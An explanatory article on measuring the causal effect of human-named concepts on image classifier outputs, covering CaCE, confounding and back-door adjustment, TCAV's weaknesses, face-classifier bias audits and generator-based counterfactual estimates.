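# Causal effects and mediation of concepts in image classifiers, and the role of confounding

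## What does it mean for a concept to cause a classifier's output?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score, often a probability between 0 and 1, for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "bicycle" or "melanoma". Most are deep neural networks trained on large collections of labelled pictures. These networks perform so many small calculations that reading them doesn't usefully explain why one face scores 0.88 for "woman" and another 0.40. Causal concept explanations are one attempt to explain such scores. Researchers choose a property that people can name, ask how the score would change if that property were added to or removed from the picture, and take the size of the change as the explanation.

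Many earlier methods instead gave each pixel a weight and drew the weights as a heat map over the picture. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, object that people do not reason at that level of detail. They recount an experiment in which 50 people judged whether a model relied on the object in a picture or on the caption printed beneath it. Only 52% judged correctly from heat maps, about what guessing would give, while people who got scores for named properties were almost always right. Such a named property is a concept, something about an image that people can recognise and label, such as eyeglasses, grey hair, a car in the street or, more abstractly, "night time".

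The case for a causal account, rather than a list of concepts that correlate with high scores, comes from the philosophy of science. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) follow the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that to explain something is to show how it would have been different under other conditions. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Correlation can't capture this difference because it has no direction, and each predicts the other equally well.

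### The path from concept to output

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard picture, a causal graph with three layers. Each concept, such as "car" or "bicycle", has an arrow to the image, and a single arrow leads from the image to the classifier's output. The arrows from concepts to the image represent the process that produced the image. For example, someone who intends to write a 7 moves the pen accordingly, which produces an image of a 7. Similarly, the objects in a street, the light, the angle and the camera together determine the pixels of a photograph.

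Goyal and colleagues draw the arrow from image to output thicker than the others because it represents the trained model itself. Anyone with access to the model can run it on any picture, as often as they like, and read the score. The arrows from concepts to image represent how the world, or some substitute for it, produces images, and nobody knows that process completely. These arrows also depend on which process is chosen. It could be the one that fills real streets with cars and bicycles, or a procedure that pastes the same cut-out car onto existing photographs. Both are legitimate, but the second is far simpler, and the same classifier may react differently to the two.

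*Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models* (2024) assumes that changing a prediction can never change the input, and that nothing except the input can cause the prediction. If the inputs are complete, it also follows that no hidden factor causes both an input and the output. This is guaranteed for pixels but not for a short list of labelled concepts, because every picture contains a great deal that nobody labelled. For example, a radiologist may mark chest X-rays for "effusion", fluid around the lung, and the marks may go together with high pneumonia scores. The network may be responding to the fluid or to something unlabelled that tends to accompany it. Sani and colleagues built their method to tell these cases apart where the data allow it.

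A classifier computes its score from pixels, and "eyeglasses" is not among its inputs, so one might object that a concept cannot cause the output. Sani and colleagues accept that the network uses only pixels and call their graph an intentionally coarse approximation. They also treat each concept as a function of the pixels, whereas Goyal and colleagues treat the concept as a cause of the pixels. The difference matters when someone wants to change the concept. If a person puts on real glasses before the photograph is taken, the physics of light determines how every pixel changes, including reflections and shadows. If the concept is instead a summary of the pixels, countless different edits would count as adding glasses, and the network might respond differently to each. Treating the concept as a cause of the pixels makes the effect of changing it well defined, but requires knowing or assuming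 how concepts turn into pixels.

### Setting a concept from outside

The formal tool for this is the structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable. The equation gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and "noise", meaning all influences left out of the model. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) illustrates this with an equation the geneticist Sewall Wright used in the 1920s, in which the severity of a symptom equals a constant times the severity of the disease, plus noise. Read causally, the equation cannot be rearranged to compute the disease from the symptom, as it could be in ordinary algebra, because treating the disease changes the symptom but suppressing the symptom does not change the disease.

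For images, Goyal and colleagues need two lines:

(C0, C1, …, Ck) = h(noise for the concepts)

I = g(C0, C1, …, Ck, noise for the image)

The first line produces the concepts, each with the value 1 (present) or 0 (absent). Because h generates them together, they may well be correlated. For example, streets with many bicycles may also have many cars. The second line turns the concepts into an image I, with independent noise for everything else that varies, such as the car's exact position.

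An intervention, written do(C0 = 1), sets C0 to 1 regardless of what h produced and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, contrast this with conditioning. Conditioning on C0 = 1 selects the pictures that already contain the concept without changing them, whereas intervening puts the concept into every picture, including those that would never have had it. On the graph, intervening deletes every arrow that points into C0.

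The causal concept effect, or CaCE, of concept C0 on classifier f is then

CaCE(C0, f) = E[f(I) | do(C0 = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C0 = 0)]

where E stands for the average over all the images that the process g can produce. In words: put the concept into every image and take the average score, take the concept out of every image and average again, then subtract. Statisticians know the same quantity from medicine as the average treatment effect. The concept plays the part of the drug and the score that of the patient's recovery.

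Suppose a car raises a classifier's "bicycle" score by 0.2 in scenes that contain a bicycle and by 0.1 in scenes that do not. If half of all scenes contain a bicycle, the CaCE of "car" is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. The weights are the shares of all scenes with and without a bicycle. They would be different if only scenes that already had cars were counted, because cars and bicycles tend to appear together.

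The definition assumes that C0 can change while every other concept stays the same. Goyal and colleagues note that this fails for mutually exclusive concepts, because switching on "night time" means switching off "daylight". *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for explanations of language models, keeps the name CaCE but lets a change in one concept affect the concepts it causes. In what follows, CaCE has the older meaning, with the other concepts held fixed.

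Many concepts have more than two values, such as hair that may be black, brown, blond or grey. For these, Goyal and colleagues compare two values at a time, a and b, and subtract the average output under do(C0 = b) from the average under do(C0 = a). To get one number for the whole concept, they fix b as a reference, usually the value the image already has, and average the differences over the other values. Their printed formula divides by the number of values, N, but a plain average would divide by N − 1, the number of alternatives to b. A classifier with several classes has one CaCE per class. With two classes whose probabilities add up to 1, the two effects are equal in size and opposite in sign.

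### Three questions about one concept

A concept can matter because it causes the true class in the world, because it predicts the class in some set of images, or because it changes a particular model's output. CaCE measures only the third, and almost any combination of the three can be true of a given concept.

Surgical ink can change a melanoma classifier's output without causing the disease or, in the test pictures, predicting it. Dermatologists sometimes mark suspicious moles with a violet skin marker. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) measured how this ink affected a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed the same 130 moles, 107 of them benign, with and without ink. The classifier classified 84.1% of the benign moles as benign without ink but only 45.8% with it, so false alarms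 rose from 17 to 58. Every mole appeared once in each condition, so the ink carried no information about the diagnosis in these pictures. The researchers suspect that inked moles were common among the melanomas in the training pictures, which would make ink a predictor there, but the measured effect does not depend on that explanation. The intervention is also about as clean as any in the field, because it used real ink on real skin.

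Goyal and colleagues imagine a bicycle classifier with the opposite pattern. Cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in its training pictures, so a car is good evidence of a bicycle. But the pictures are varied enough for the network to learn what a bicycle looks like, and editing out the cars barely changes its bicycle score. Scores based on correlation would overstate the effect of cars here, because cars predict the class but have almost no effect on the model's output.

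A concept's effect in the world can also differ in size from its effect on a model. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) used restaurant reviews, where both effects can be measured. People rewrote 2,299 reviews to change one aspect of the meal, such as the food, and other people rated the results from one to five stars. In one toy example, a four-star review drops to two stars when "excellent lobster" becomes "terrible lobster". That drop is the effect on the true label. The change in a model's predicted rating for the same two texts can be larger or smaller. Toker and colleagues made the same comparison in artificial worlds whose equations they wrote, including one for screening job applicants. Models fine-tuned on data from these worlds could follow the effects built into them. Some large language models, including GPT-4o, hardly reacted to demographic concepts such as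 race, possibly because their developers had trained that sensitivity out.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, avoid this confusion by writing y for the true attribute and ŷ for the model's prediction. The image always causes ŷ, but it hardly ever makes sense to say that it causes y, since a photograph does not make anyone young. The prediction ŷ is the right target for someone auditing a classifier, but not for someone who wants to learn about skin cancer, because probing the model cannot show what causes the disease.

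### One image or many

CaCE is a global effect, averaged over a whole class or dataset. The local version, which Abraham and colleagues call the individual causal concept effect, is the change in the classifier's output for a single picture when one concept changes and everything else, including the noise, stays fixed. Goyal and colleagues give an example from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits with labels for features such as hair and glasses. They trained a classifier on a selection in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. It gave one face with glasses a 0.88 probability of being a woman, and a generated version of the same face without glasses 0.40, so the glasses had an effect of 0.48 on that picture. For another face, and a classifier trained on a more even 60–40 split, the scores were 0.94 and 0.92, a negligible effect of 0.02.

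The global effect is the average of the local effects, so opposite local effects can cancel out. If a concept raises the score by 0.3 in half the pictures and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, its CaCE is zero. Local effects are harder to establish than global ones. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on interpreting language models, sorts causal questions by the evidence they need. Observation can show whether two things go together, but interventions are needed to show whether changing one changes the other on average. Finding out what would have happened in a particular case also requires a comparison with something that did not occur. For a photograph of someone wearing glasses, that means a picture of the same face at the same instant without them.

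A global effect also depends on which pictures are averaged. Bjøru and colleagues trained a classifier to sort CelebA portraits into young and old, then used an image generator to turn people's hair grey. Their measure differs slightly from CaCE. Among people without grey hair whom the classifier had labelled young, they computed the probability that grey hair would change the label to old. It was 0.318 overall, but 0.580 for the men and 0.181 for the women. The overall figure is the average weighted by the group's 519 men and 986 women. With four men to every woman, it would have been 0.50 for the same classifier. The absolute numbers should be treated with some caution because the generator drew grey hair rather badly, and the poor image quality may have caused some of the changes. Even with a better generator, however, the effect would depend on the mix of people, so a description of the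 effect is incomplete unless it specifies the group.

### Confounders and mediators

A confounder is a common cause of two other variables. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give the example of ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise and fall together because hot weather increases both. In the causal diagram, one arrow runs from temperature to ice cream sales and another from temperature to crime, with no arrow between sales and crime. Closing every ice cream shop would remove the arrow from temperature to sales but would not affect crime. In street photographs, the type of street can be a confounder. Busy streets have more cars and more bicycles, and the bicycles raise the classifier's bicycle score. Pictures with cars will then have higher bicycle scores on average, even if the network makes no use of cars.

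A mediator lies on the way from cause to effect. In the medical example from the same chapter, a drug affects recovery partly by changing the patient's blood pressure and partly in other ways, which the diagram shows as a direct arrow from drug to recovery. Age and grey hair can be related in the same way in portraits. Ageing turns hair grey, which moves the classifier towards "old", and it also causes wrinkles, which may move the classifier independently of the hair. Mediation analysis splits the effect of age into the part that goes through the hair and the part that does not. A group of the network's internal units can also be a mediator, because the image affects the output only through the network's layers.

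Confounders and mediators need opposite treatment. Comparing only pictures from the same kind of street removes a false effect of cars, but comparing only people with the same hair colour removes a real part of the effect of age. The data alone do not show whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. Pearl points out that a mediator also meets the usual statistical description of a confounder, because it is associated with both the cause and the outcome. He concludes that any correction for confounding needs some causal judgement from outside the data.

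Bjøru and colleagues had to decide whether to draw an arrow from gender to smiling in their causal graph for CelebA, where the two are associated. If women smile more because society expects them to, those expectations are a mediator, and the arrow can reasonably stand for the path through them. The arrow should be removed if the association comes from how the photographs were selected, because selection is then a confounder. They kept the arrow, but modelled age and gender as independent even though these are also associated in the data.

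## Why can a concept look important when the classifier ignores it?

The easiest way to find out whether cars raise a bicycle classifier's score is to sort photographs into those with a car and those without, then compare the average scores. This requires no editing, only labels. The result is the conditional difference,

E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0]

which is the formula for CaCE without the do-operator. Goyal and colleagues use it as a baseline under the name ConExp. It can be large even for a concept that has no effect at all on the classifier.

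In an invented collection of 1,000 photographs, half are street scenes. Cars appear in 90% of the street scenes and 10% of the other pictures, and so do bicycles. Within each kind of scene the two are independent, so a street scene with a car is no more likely to have a bicycle than a street scene without a car. The classifier gives a score of 0.9 to every picture with a bicycle and 0.1 to every picture without one. Adding or removing a car never changes the score, so the causal effect of "car" is 0.

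Of the 500 pictures with a car, 450 are street scenes, and 405 of those have a bicycle. Another 5 bicycle pictures are among the remaining 50. In total, 410 of the 500 pictures (82%) have a bicycle, so their average score is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. Only 90 of the 500 pictures without a car have a bicycle, so their average score is 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.1 = 0.244. The conditional difference is 0.756 − 0.244 = 0.512, while a bicycle itself raises the score by only 0.8.

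The conditional difference can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect. Suppose the classifier subtracted 0.1 from the score of every picture with a car. The average score for those pictures would fall to 0.656 and the conditional difference to 0.412, so cars would still appear to raise the score.

### Comparing within scenes

The difference disappears once streets are compared only with streets. Bicycles appear in 90% of the street scenes with a car and 90% of those without, so both groups average 0.82. In the other pictures both groups average 0.18. The two overall averages differ only because they mix these numbers in different proportions:

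with a car: 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756

without a car: 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.244

Back-door adjustment gives both groups the same mixture, the one found in the whole collection. With S for the kind of scene, the formula is

E[f(I) | do(C = c)] = Σₛ E[f(I) | C = c, S = s] × P(S = s)

Here, back-door adjustment gives 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.50 both with and without a car, so the estimated effect is correctly 0. The method is named after back-door paths in the causal graph. *Causal reasoning in typical computer vision tasks* (2023) defines these as paths from cause to outcome that begin with an arrow pointing into the cause. In the example, the path is car ← scene → bicycle → image → output.

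The formula follows in three steps, which *Chest X-ray Image Classification* (2023) sets out for medical images. If an experimenter places cars in pictures by coin toss, the average score for pictures given a car is the average within each kind of scene, weighted by that scene's share of those pictures. First, the coin toss doesn't depend on the scene, so streets are equally common among pictures with and without a car. Second, placing cars doesn't turn other places into streets, so the share of streets is still the original P(S = s), one half. Third, within one kind of scene, the average score is the same whether the cars were already there or the experimenter put them there. Substituting these facts into the weighted average gives the formula.

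The argument depends most on the third step. That step would fail if something within street scenes still linked cars to bicycles, such as whether the street is in a city centre or a suburb. The scene label would then be too coarse, and part of the false effect would remain.

Labelling the bicycles would work as well as labelling the scene, because the bicycles lie on the same back-door path. Every picture with a bicycle scores 0.9 with or without a car, and every picture without one scores 0.1, so the car makes no difference among pictures with the same bicycle label. The labels must block every back-door path, which in practice means labelling every confounder or something between it and the output.

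### Why labels are seldom enough

Adjustment also needs every combination of values to occur in the data. The invented collection has 50 streets without a car and 50 other pictures with one, which is enough to compute all four averages. If every street had a car, there would be no data for computing the average for streets without cars. Each additional confounder makes such gaps more likely because it increases the number of combinations. The CelebA portraits have 40 yes-or-no labels, which allow about a trillion combinations. Nearly all of these have no pictures, so researchers have to fill the gaps with a statistical model and assume that its form is correct.

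Goyal and colleagues think that back-door adjustment is mostly unavailable for natural images, mainly because nobody knows the complete causal graph behind them. Labelling everything that may accompany a concept is also unlikely to be possible. Adjusting for the pixels instead would not work, because the pixels are effects of the concept. They are also all the classifier receives, so fixing them fixes the score, and the adjustment would give an effect of 0 for every concept in every classifier.

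*Causal reasoning in typical computer vision tasks* recommends a second technique, front-door adjustment, for confounders that haven't been measured. It uses an intermediate variable that carries the effect from cause to outcome. The image doesn't qualify as that variable, even though concepts affect the score only through it, because the method requires that the confounder not reach the intermediate variable by another route. The kind of scene does affect the image by other routes, through the bicycles among other things.

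The objection to adjustment is strongest for photographs collected without any plan. Adjustment can work when researchers built the pictures themselves, or when a few labels cover whatever varies together with the concept. Researchers have to judge whether the labels do so from what they know about the pictures, because they cannot determine it from the scores.

### How TCAV works

Methods that use a network's internal activations may also have these difficulties. The best known is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. In their standard example, TCAV measures how much stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score.

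The analyst collects pictures of striped things, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random pictures, then runs both sets through the network and records the activations, the numbers that the units in one chosen layer produce. Each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A simple linear classifier, or probe, finds a flat boundary between the striped points and the random ones. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side.

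The next step is to take pictures of zebras and ask whether the zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly along v. For a picture x, the rate of change is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) stands for the activations and h for the rest of the network, from that layer to the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is above zero. It ignores the size of S(x), so a tiny rise counts as much as a large one. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

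Yeh and colleagues call TCAV associative and CaCE causal. That is fair of TCAV as a whole, although its derivative is a kind of intervention, since it measures how the score responds when the activations change. The correlation enters earlier, when the analyst names a direction "stripes" because it separates striped pictures from others. Anything that usually accompanies stripes in the example pictures can become part of that direction.

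Suppose a layer processing the invented street photographs has two units, one equal to 1 when there is a bicycle and the other equal to 1 when there is a car, and the score is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the bicycle unit. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes a simple way to obtain a concept vector by subtracting the average activations without the concept from the average with it. For "car" this gives (0.64, 1), because bicycles appear in 82% of the pictures with cars and 18% of the rest. For "bicycle" it gives (1, 0.64). The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.91, where 0 means they are at right angles and 1 means they point in the same direction.

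A step along the "car" vector therefore also increases the bicycle unit, and the score rises at a rate of 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512, which equals the conditional difference. (Scaling the vector to length 1, as TCAV does, changes the number but not the sign.) The score rises in every picture, so the TCAV score for "car" is 1.0. A much weaker correlation between cars and bicycles would also give 1.0, because TCAV counts only the sign.

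The original TCAV software uses a different linear method, a support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. With these two units, it would separate the pictures by the car unit alone and find no effect. But a network that doesn't use cars to classify images probably wouldn't keep a car unit. If the layer has only the bicycle unit, the most accurate probe would predict a car whenever there is a bicycle. It would be right for 82% of the photographs and seem like a reasonably good car detector. Repeating the procedure with new random pictures would not reveal the mistake, because the correlation between bicycles and cars would be there every time.

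### Evidence from real concept vectors

Kim and colleagues noticed that the vectors for related concepts, such as brown and black hair, are often far from perpendicular, which they regarded as natural. They also used a vector for "CEO" to rank pictures of stripes, and the top three were pinstripes, presumably because chief executives wear suits and ties. Beards and neckties often appear together in CelebA's pictures of men, and in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found that the vectors for these two concepts point in similar directions.

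In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how much of a concept's vector can come from things that tend to appear with it. They trained ordinary probes for 148 kinds of object in a widely used image network. For "horse", for example, they then collected 50 pictures without horses that the probe had wrongly marked as containing one, and trained a second probe to treat these as the horse pictures. Averaged over all the concepts, the second probes identified the real object with 74% accuracy despite having no examples of it in training, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

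The two sets of vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors of "sink" and "toilet". Some of that similarity must come from the design, because the first probe chose the training pictures for the second. The 74% is harder to explain by the design. It means that a probe's accuracy, the usual check on a concept vector, is of little use for telling whether the vector represents the concept or its surroundings.

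Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested how the problem affects TCAV scores, using artificial pictures of coloured and textured shapes. They trained one network on pictures in which every combination was equally likely, another on pictures in which only triangles could be red, and a third on pictures in which red and triangle always occurred together. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" were more alike in each successive network, and in the third they were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept. When the task was to detect striped triangles, "red" received a high TCAV score in the second network but not in the first, even though colour is irrelevant to that task.

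Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the second network probably doesn't use red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because a network could add a little to the score for red and still classify every picture correctly. Recolouring the shapes and recording the change in score would show whether this network does.

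Several researchers have tried to fix the vectors. Erogullari and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the vectors for different concepts towards right angles, and report that the vectors still separate pictures with and without each concept nearly as well as before. They warn that too strong a penalty would produce directions that are at right angles but meaningless. Changing a vector's direction also can't isolate a concept that the layer doesn't represent separately. *α-TCAV* (2026) addresses another weakness, the all-or-nothing count of positive derivatives, which can make scores vary a lot between runs. Reducing that variation would still leave the influence of the bicycles in the score.

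### The coloured bars

The clearest test of these measures uses a case where the true effect is known. Goyal and colleagues generated pictures, each containing one red or green bar, and trained small networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Because they controlled how the pictures were made, they could switch only the colour of a bar and record the change in the output. The average change is the true CaCE of colour.

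When red and green were equally common in both classes, colour had no effect on the network's predictions, and the TCAV score for colour was also zero. The researchers then made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. With enough training data, the network still learned to make the same prediction for a bar in either colour. The true effect of colour therefore remained zero, but its TCAV score rose to 1.0, the maximum.

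They then varied the split and repeated the experiment with photographs of bathrooms and showers into which they had pasted a cut-out object at a fixed place and size. The table compares the true effect with the two measures made without intervening on the picture.

| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | True effect | Conditional difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
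| Red bar | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The conditional differences for the bars are close to what we would expect from a network that ignores colour and always gets the orientation right. With equally large classes and a 60–40 split, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones are horizontal, so such a network's average outputs would differ by 0.20. The measured difference was 0.21. With a 99–1 split, the expected difference is 0.98, and the measured difference was 1.00. In that case the network did use colour, with a true effect of 0.58, but the conditional difference would have been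 almost the same if it had not, because it reflects the correlation between colour and orientation in the pictures much more than the network's use of colour.

A TCAV score is a share of pictures, not a change in probability. Its neutral value in the significance test is 0.5, so a score of 0.76 is not as far from a true effect of 0.00 as it looks. A more serious problem is that TCAV gave the maximum score both to the network trained on the 90–10 split (1.0), which ignored colour, and to the network trained on the 99–1 split (1.00), which relied on it heavily.

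Back-door adjustment would have worked for the bars, since orientation is the only thing linked to colour. This would mean comparing red horizontal bars with green horizontal bars, doing the same for vertical bars, and averaging the two results. With a 99–1 split, though, each comparison would depend on one bar in a hundred.

### Confounding in training and in the explanation

The bars also show that a correlation in the training pictures can teach the network to rely on a concept. When 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical bars are red, colour alone gives the right answer 99 times in 100, and the network learned to use it. In the pictures used for the explanation, the same correlation can make a network appear to rely on a concept that it ignores, as happened with the 60–40 split.

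An intervention should measure the effect of 0.58 and remove the 0.21. The 0.58 is a real effect of colour on the network's output, even though colour has nothing to do with whether a bar is horizontal. A method that "corrected" it to zero would hide the kind of fault that explanations are supposed to find. The 0.21 comes entirely from the choice of pictures and would disappear if we tested the same network on a balanced set.

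A correlation between a concept and a class in the training data is not enough to show how much the network relies on the concept. Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because their network easily confused them. When two kinds of room were easy to tell apart, networks tended to ignore the pasted object, however well it predicted the class. In another test, they coloured handwritten digits, giving each digit its own typical colour. Colour affected a large network more than a simple one trained on the same pictures. Because a network's reliance on a concept can depend on the amount of data, the difficulty of the task and the size of the network, the effect has to be measured on the trained network.

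More varied training pictures may reduce a classifier's reliance on a concept, but changing the training data won't help if that reliance exists only in the explanation. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem for text. A sentiment classifier may give low scores to news articles that mention a certain politician only because those articles tend to contain harsh adjectives. The scores would then look like political bias even though the classifier is not responding to the politician.

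### Two audits of the same face classifiers

Audits of face classifiers can reach different conclusions about skin colour depending on whether they sort pictures or change them. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. It used the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits of members of parliament from African and Scandinavian countries, chosen to balance gender and skin colour. The programs made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on any other group.

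Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, asked whether skin colour caused those mistakes. They trained two gender classifiers, one on CelebA and one on FairFace, a more balanced collection. On their copy of the parliamentary portraits, both classifiers did worst on dark-skinned women, as the commercial programs had. But hair length was correlated with skin colour in the portraits. Almost no light-skinned women had short hair, and very few men had long hair. A classifier that used short hair as a sign of a man would therefore make most of its mistakes on dark-skinned women, even if it ignored skin colour.

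For the experimental audit, researchers used a face generator to produce 1,000 sets of eight matched faces. The faces in each set combined light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and a male or female appearance, while other features stayed as constant as the generator allowed. Five people rated each face on each of several attributes, including age, make-up, facial hair and how fake it looked. The researchers counted a face as male or female by these ratings, not by what the generator was supposed to produce. After they discarded unrealistic or ambiguous faces, and then children and teenagers, 5,335 pictures remained.

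On these faces, changing the skin tone did not consistently change the error rate. Women with short hair were misclassified more often than women with longer hair. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts the chance of an error from all the rated attributes together. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age had significant effects, while the effect of skin colour was negligible. The first audit suggests adding more dark-skinned women to the training pictures, whereas the second suggests adding more children, and more short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour.

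The experimental result is consistent with the original audit's finding that dark-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits were misclassified more often. The dispute is about the cause, and the evidence on that is good but incomplete. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their own two classifiers, not the commercial programs. Their generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which may explain why long hair did not increase errors for men. It also tended to add earrings when it made a dark-skinned face female. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression could not adjust for them. If the classifiers treated earrings as a sign of a woman, those faces would have been easier to classify, which could have hidden a real effect of skin colour.

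Some later audits with matched faces still found that demographic attributes had an effect. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, applied the approach to programs that decide whether two pictures show the same person. They used 10,200 generated faces and 555,000 human judgements, and all three programs were less accurate for Black and East Asian faces than for white ones. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model*, studied how CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a piece of text, matches faces to words such as "friendly". Age, gender and race all affected its responses, with the most extreme values for Black women. Smiling had a larger effect than age, and lighting had about the same effect as age, so an audit that leaves out expression and lighting could easily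 attribute their effects to age or race.

The measured effect of a concept can depend on the pictures in which it is changed, so Balakrishnan and colleagues go too far in arguing that experimental measurements belong to the algorithm and hold for any population. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in 54 generated and 210 real faces, then ran them through four programs that rate picture quality. One of them, LAION-Aesthetics, strongly favoured darker skin on the generated faces. On the real faces it slightly favoured lighter skin, with a preference less than a sixth as large. It scored real faces highest when they were close to the unaltered original, and lower when the skin was changed in either direction. Shifting the brightness of everything except the skin lowered its scores by a similar amount, which suggests that it was reacting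 mainly to the editing.

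## How is a concept changed in an image while everything else stays the same?

An edited picture shows a concept's effect only if the edit changed nothing else that the classifier responds to. An image generator that adds glasses to a portrait may also make the face look older, and a program that removes a car from a street scene may leave a smear where the car stood. The change in the classifier's score then includes the effect of the older face or the smear. Xu's result for LAION-Aesthetics was an extreme case of this error. The size of the error depends on how the researchers make the edit.

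### Building the pictures by hand

Researchers have the most control when they make the pictures themselves. Goyal and colleagues pasted an object into pictures of bathrooms and showers, so they could show every room with and without it while keeping everything outside the cut-out identical. The average difference in score between the two versions is the true CaCE for this way of making pictures. Measuring it requires no causal graph or labels for the rest of the room, because only the object changes.

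However, the result applies only to one cut-out, of one size, in one place. A pasted dog also casts no shadow, has an unnaturally sharp outline, and hides the tiles behind it. A classifier trained on such pictures could show the same measured effect if it had learned to recognise the outline rather than the dog. A real dog on a bathroom floor might change the score much less.

Many concepts can't be changed by pasting a cut-out into an image. Goyal and colleagues give the example of measuring how much a classifier that recognises doctors is affected by the doctor being a man. The ideal experiment would replace each man with a woman in the same clothes and the same position. Since pasting can't do this, they used image generators, and tested how closely the generators could estimate a concept's true effect by using their hand-built pictures.

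### Decoding the same picture twice

The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, the latent vector z, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the picture from z. Both networks also receive the concept label C and the class label L. Since C indicates whether the picture contains the object, z ideally stores only the rest, such as the layout of the room and the light. Training also keeps the latent vectors close to a simple known distribution, so a vector drawn at random from that distribution decodes into a plausible new picture.

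Goyal and colleagues get two estimates from this generator. Dec-CaCE uses only the decoder, G. They draw a random z, decode it once with the concept and once without, keep the class label the same, and subtract the classifier's scores. The average over many draws is

Dec-CaCE = E[f(G(z, C = 1, L)) − f(G(z, C = 0, L))]

Both pictures are invented, so Dec-CaCE can't explain the score of a particular photograph. For that, Goyal and colleagues use EncDec-CaCE. They encode a real photograph I with its true labels, flip the concept label and decode. If the photograph contains the concept, the estimate is

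EncDec-CaCE(I) = f(I) − f(G(z, C = 0, L))

If the photograph lacks the concept, the estimated effect is the score of the version with the concept added minus the score of the original. The effect of 0.48 that glasses had on one CelebA portrait was estimated this way. Averaging over many photographs gives a global estimate.

The table compares both estimates with a reference effect. For the pasted object, the reference is the true effect. For blonde hair in CelebA, where the classifier distinguishes women from men, the reference comes from another image generator, StarGAN.

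| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | Reference effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.328 | 0.31 | 0.291 | 0.49 |
| Pasted object | 95% and 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |
| Blonde hair | 60% and 40% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.05 | 0.152 |
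| Blonde hair | 99% and 50% | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.174 | 0.376 |
| Blonde hair | 98% and 2% | 0.448 | 0.537 | 0.44 | 0.706 |
| Blonde hair | 99% and 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 |

For the pasted object, Dec-CaCE was always closer to the true effect than the conditional difference was. With the 99–1 split, its error was 0.043, compared with 0.147 for the conditional difference. The EncDec-CaCE estimate was only half the true effect.

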